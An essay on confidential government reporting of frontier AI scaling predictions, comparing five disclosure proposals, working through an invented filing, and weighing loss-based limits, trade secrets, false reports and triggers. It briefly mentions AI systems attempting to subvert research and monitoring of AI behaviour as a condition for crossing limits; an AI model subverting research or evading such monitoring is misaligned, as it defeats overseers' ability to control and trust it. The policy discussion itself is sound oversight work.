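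In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for more public disclosure. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a vetoed California AI bill, but they agreed on four measures. Developers would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, but not how they had achieved it, and could announce it anonymously through the US AI Safety Institute. They would also publish the goals they train their models to follow and, with redactions, their arguments that the models are safe. The fourth measure was whistleblower protection.

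*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and the effects of this. It recommends that governments set up confidential reporting and names four promising candidates: AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, how a company divides its compute, and compute's share of research spending. The paper rates the division of compute as highly sensitive, but rates the sensitivity of yearly gains in compute efficiency as only low to moderate, because leading companies might want to advertise them. The rating for efficiency gains now looks optimistic, since Anthropic later redacted estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's report.

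*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code or generating training data. It proposes that developers report, for example, how these models' abilities differ from those of public models and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

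| Proposal | Who receives the report | When it is due | How others could check it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Governments; experts and developers for safety matters | Left open | Approved auditors, with penalties for false reports | No separate public report |
| Ball and Kokotajlo, in TIME | The public, perhaps through a government institute | When a major capability first appears | Whistleblowers and public criticism | The capability and a redacted safety argument |
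| Belfield | The public or trusted governments, depending on the item | Before a large run | Comparing dates, compute, data and expected capability | The less sensitive items |
| Chan and colleagues | Governments and selected auditors | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Third parties that confirm or collect the data | Possibly industry-wide totals |
| Charnock and colleagues | Regulators and trusted evaluators | After a significant change, or every 90 days if sooner | Evaluators with access to the models | A general summary |

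None of the five proposals includes reporting the developer's scaling fit. Belfield comes closest, proposing that officials use scaling laws to check whether the planned compute, data and capabilities are consistent. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting duties should be quite specific, since what governments need to ask for is relatively clear. The vaguer wording of the revoked federal rule did not require any company to volunteer a scaling fit.

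### A hypothetical filing

The developer and all the results in this example are invented. On 1 April 2027, the developer tells a regulator that it will start a large run on 1 June. It has fitted the results of its smaller runs with

L = 0.50 + 0.40 × C^(−0.10)

where L is the loss on computer code kept out of training, and C is pretraining compute in units of 10^24 FLOP. It plans to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so C is 500 and the predicted loss is 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.537, or 0.715. It also predicts how the finished model will do on a set of cyberattack tasks held by the regulator. From its earlier models, it expects that score to rise by 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. After the run, it reports the results.

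| Item | Filed before the run | Filed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Loss after pretraining | 0.715 (range 0.710 to 0.720) | 0.700 |
| Success on cyberattack tasks | 40 per cent (range 30 to 50) | 62 per cent |

Officials can do a first check before training starts by comparing the planned schedule with the time pretraining should take. If the developer plans to use 100,000 Blackwell chips at 40 per cent utilisation, pretraining should take about 58 days. If the filing lists 120 days, the chips could perform about 10^27 operations in that time, about twice what pretraining needs, and officials should ask what the extra computation is for.

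The loss was only 0.015 below the prediction, but under the filed formula, reaching 0.700 should have taken twice as much compute as the developer used. The formula gives 0.700 when C^(−0.10) equals 0.5, which requires C to be 2^10, or 1,024.

The regulator then needs to know why the result differed from the prediction. The developer may have improved its method after filing the prediction, which the training log would show. The method may also have an advantage that grows with scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older kind of network, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Or some of the test code may have leaked into the training data, which a fresh test would reveal.

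A small experiment can distinguish between the first two explanations. The developer trains another model with its final method and 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the original pretraining compute. The filed formula predicts a loss of 0.900. If the method is twice as efficient at every scale, the loss should be about 0.872. If the advantage appears only in large runs, the loss should stay near 0.900, and the regulator has more reason to worry about the next model. For example, an exponent of 0.1115 instead of 0.10 would explain both a loss near 0.900 in the small run and the original run's result. The advantage would then grow from 2.0 times to about 2.7 times in a run ten times larger than the original.

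The cyberattack score is the more urgent finding. The model scored 62 per cent, 22 points above the filed prediction. Doubling pretraining compute should have added about 5 points, so most of the excess must have come from something else, probably reinforcement learning. Officials should ask about that first. Without the prediction, they would have known the score but not that it was unexpectedly high.

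### Loss as a shared limit

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently used loss figures in a public argument about limits on AI capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on such limits. They would be based partly on perplexity (loss is the logarithm of perplexity), according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Under his proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour met a specified standard. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

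A filing like the invented example would help officials apply such a limit. If developers had agreed to stop at 0.71, the predicted result would have fallen just short of the limit, but the model would have crossed it. The regulator would therefore want measurements during the run. The developer would have to file a predicted loss curve for the whole run, because loss partway through is higher than a formula for finished runs suggests.

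Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling study and later co-founded Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He pointed out that the companies' figures aren't comparable because each measures loss on its own code. A regulator could make them comparable by having every developer test its models on the same secret text and report loss per character rather than per token, since tokenizers differ.

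Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. This objection is harder to answer, because GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Regulators would therefore need predictions for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Still, two leading companies have now published their losses, which makes it harder to argue that a loss figure is too sensitive for a confidential filing.

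### What the public could learn later

If these filings stayed secret, public forecasters would know no more than before. Ball and Kokotajlo objected to secrecy more broadly, warning in TIME that only the companies and a few senior officials might know about very capable systems. They considered this incompatible with republican government. Announcing new capabilities without disclosing the methods would partly address their concern, but it would not tell forecasters how fast the methods were improving. A statistical office could provide that information.

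Suppose that five developers file results in 2027. Their runs perform as well as the formulas they filed a year earlier would have predicted with 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.1 times as much compute. The office publishes the geometric mean, 2.1, at the end of 2028. Forecasters would then have a measured rate of progress in pretraining, one of the figures Cunningham's team lacked. Public estimates range from 1.5 to 3 times a year. The office could also publish how many runs beat their predicted range, which would show how often the people with the best data underestimate the results of scaling.

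The average reveals nothing about any company's method and little about its results. The developer at 2.0 could calculate that the other four averaged about 2.1, but not which of them was ahead. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure. If the published geometric mean were 2.2 and one developer's figure were 2.0, the other's would be 2.2² / 2.0, or about 2.4. Total compute is harder to publish safely. If four developers used 10^26 FLOP each and a fifth used 2 × 10^27, the total would be only 20 per cent above the fifth's figure. Statistical offices usually withhold totals that come from very few companies or mostly from one, and few companies train models at this scale.

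Releasing the statistic a year late gives further protection, because rivals would probably have matched the abilities of the models it covers by then. Even open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. Forecasters studying long trends could accept the wait, but year-old figures would be of little use to the AI Futures Project, which in November 2026 was forecasting events for the following year.

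### Trade secrets and the comparison with drugs

Companies in other industries already share confidential information with regulators. Kolt and colleagues point to aviation regulators, who can inspect new aircraft technology thoroughly, and to financial regulators, who have privileged access to new products. Charnock and colleagues recommend the secure document transfers that auditors use, and cite the US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent for redacting public documents.

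Drug approval is a useful comparison because drug companies have valuable secrets that the regulator needs to see. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration how it makes the drug, along with the trial results. Federal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets, and the agency removes them from the reviews it publishes after approval. This supports the idea that a government can examine a method closely and publish its conclusions without publishing the method.

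The comparison with drug approval fails in several ways. A drug company has a strong reason to file complete information because it can't sell the drug without approval, whereas an AI developer in the United States needs no approval to train a model or use it internally. Patents let a drug company reveal its molecule and still stop others from copying it. But a rival could copy a training method inside its own data centre without anyone noticing, and an employee can remember the important part of it. An approved drug keeps the same composition, but AI developers keep changing their models. Drug regulators have no strategic interest in using a company's methods to get ahead of another country, but governments want powerful AI for defence. Confidentiality rules from drug approval would therefore protect AI developers from competitors better than from their own governments.

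### Theft, staffing, false reports and racing

Spies could steal filings from the government. Kolt and colleagues would send information only to agencies that can protect it, and would let developers withhold some of it from other parts of government. Governments can also reduce the risk by asking for less. The invented filing contains a formula and a few predictions, but no data mixture or training code. Officials could inspect the training log on the company's own computers, as embedded evaluators do with some records. A spy could still learn from a filing that a company had doubled its efficiency and decide to target that company next, but this risk is much smaller than the risk of storing full training methods in a government office.

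A regulator may also have too few people to read the filings, or too few who understand them. Routine reading should be manageable. If a law covered 15 companies, the upper estimate for the revoked federal rule, and each sent eight filings a year that each took an analyst a week to read, the work would take 120 analyst-weeks a year, or about three full-time staff. If companies file predictions in advance, staff can spend most of their time on the runs that miss them. But explaining a surprise takes rarer skills, and AI companies can pay far more for them. Kolt and colleagues reply that a reporting law should come with money for expert staff. The scheme depends on that funding, which reporting itself does not provide.

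Companies might also lie. Chan and colleagues note that a company could understate how far it has automated research for fear of government intervention. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their statements form a record that others can later hold against them. That view is too optimistic when nobody outside the company can find out the truth.

A series of predictions is harder to falsify than a single report. If the hypothetical developer wanted to hide its doubled efficiency, it could file a predicted loss of 0.700 from the start, and the result would match. But officials would see the change because the older formula in its previous filing gives 0.715. To hide the change, the developer would need to have falsified that filing too, which an evaluator with access to the logs could catch. Developers could also file very wide ranges to avoid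 being wrong, so the regulator should judge predictions on precision as well as accuracy.

Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage companies from testing rigorously, and a duty to disclose forecasts could similarly discourage careful forecasting. They propose protecting companies from legal liability for what they report, with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Under such a rule, the government would question a company about an honest prediction that turned out wrong but would not fine it.

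The objection that reporting could lead governments to race is the hardest to answer. An official who learns that a domestic company has doubled its efficiency might want to slow it down, but might equally urge it to go faster or tell the military. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that companies might speed up their own automated research if they learned that a competitor had moved more compute to it. A government could reduce the risk by sending filings to an independent safety agency and keeping methods out of them. It might also feel less pressure to hurry if the filings showed that its companies were well ahead. But a president or prime minister who wanted the information could probably get it, with or without a reporting law. People have argued both that reporting would cause this harm and that better information would calm a race, but neither effect has been demonstrated.

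### Training, internal use or release

The choice of trigger matters more now because developers may keep their strongest models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge the size of the gap. But it is easy to believe that the gap exists, since an unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

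A disclosure duty that starts at release would give regulators no warning about models that a company never releases. Anthropic proposed this kind of duty in 2025, under which developers would publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability. That timing suits customers, who need the information when they start using the model.

Starting reports at internal use would cover those models, but the first report could still come late. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos widely inside the company during the later stages of its development. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before deploying Mythos Preview widely inside the company. If internal deployment triggered the first report, officials would have about a day to respond, or no time if the report were due after deployment. The 90-day schedule is better for tracking how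 a company's use of its models changes.

Reporting at the start of training gives the most warning, and Anthropic has publicly accepted part of the reasoning for it. The company told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility "starts in training". It also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. These statements don't commit the company to filing its scaling fits with a government, but accepting responsibility from training onward is hard to reconcile with arguing that oversight should begin only at release.

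A report at the start of pretraining would contain only predictions and would miss reinforcement learning added later to an existing model. It would therefore be best to require developers to report a prediction before any large training run, including reinforcement-learning runs, and the results before they use the model widely within the company. They would then update the report when the model or its use changed significantly. In the invented case, the regulator would have had the prediction two months before training began, and would have known about the 22-point surprise before the company started using the model to develop its successor.
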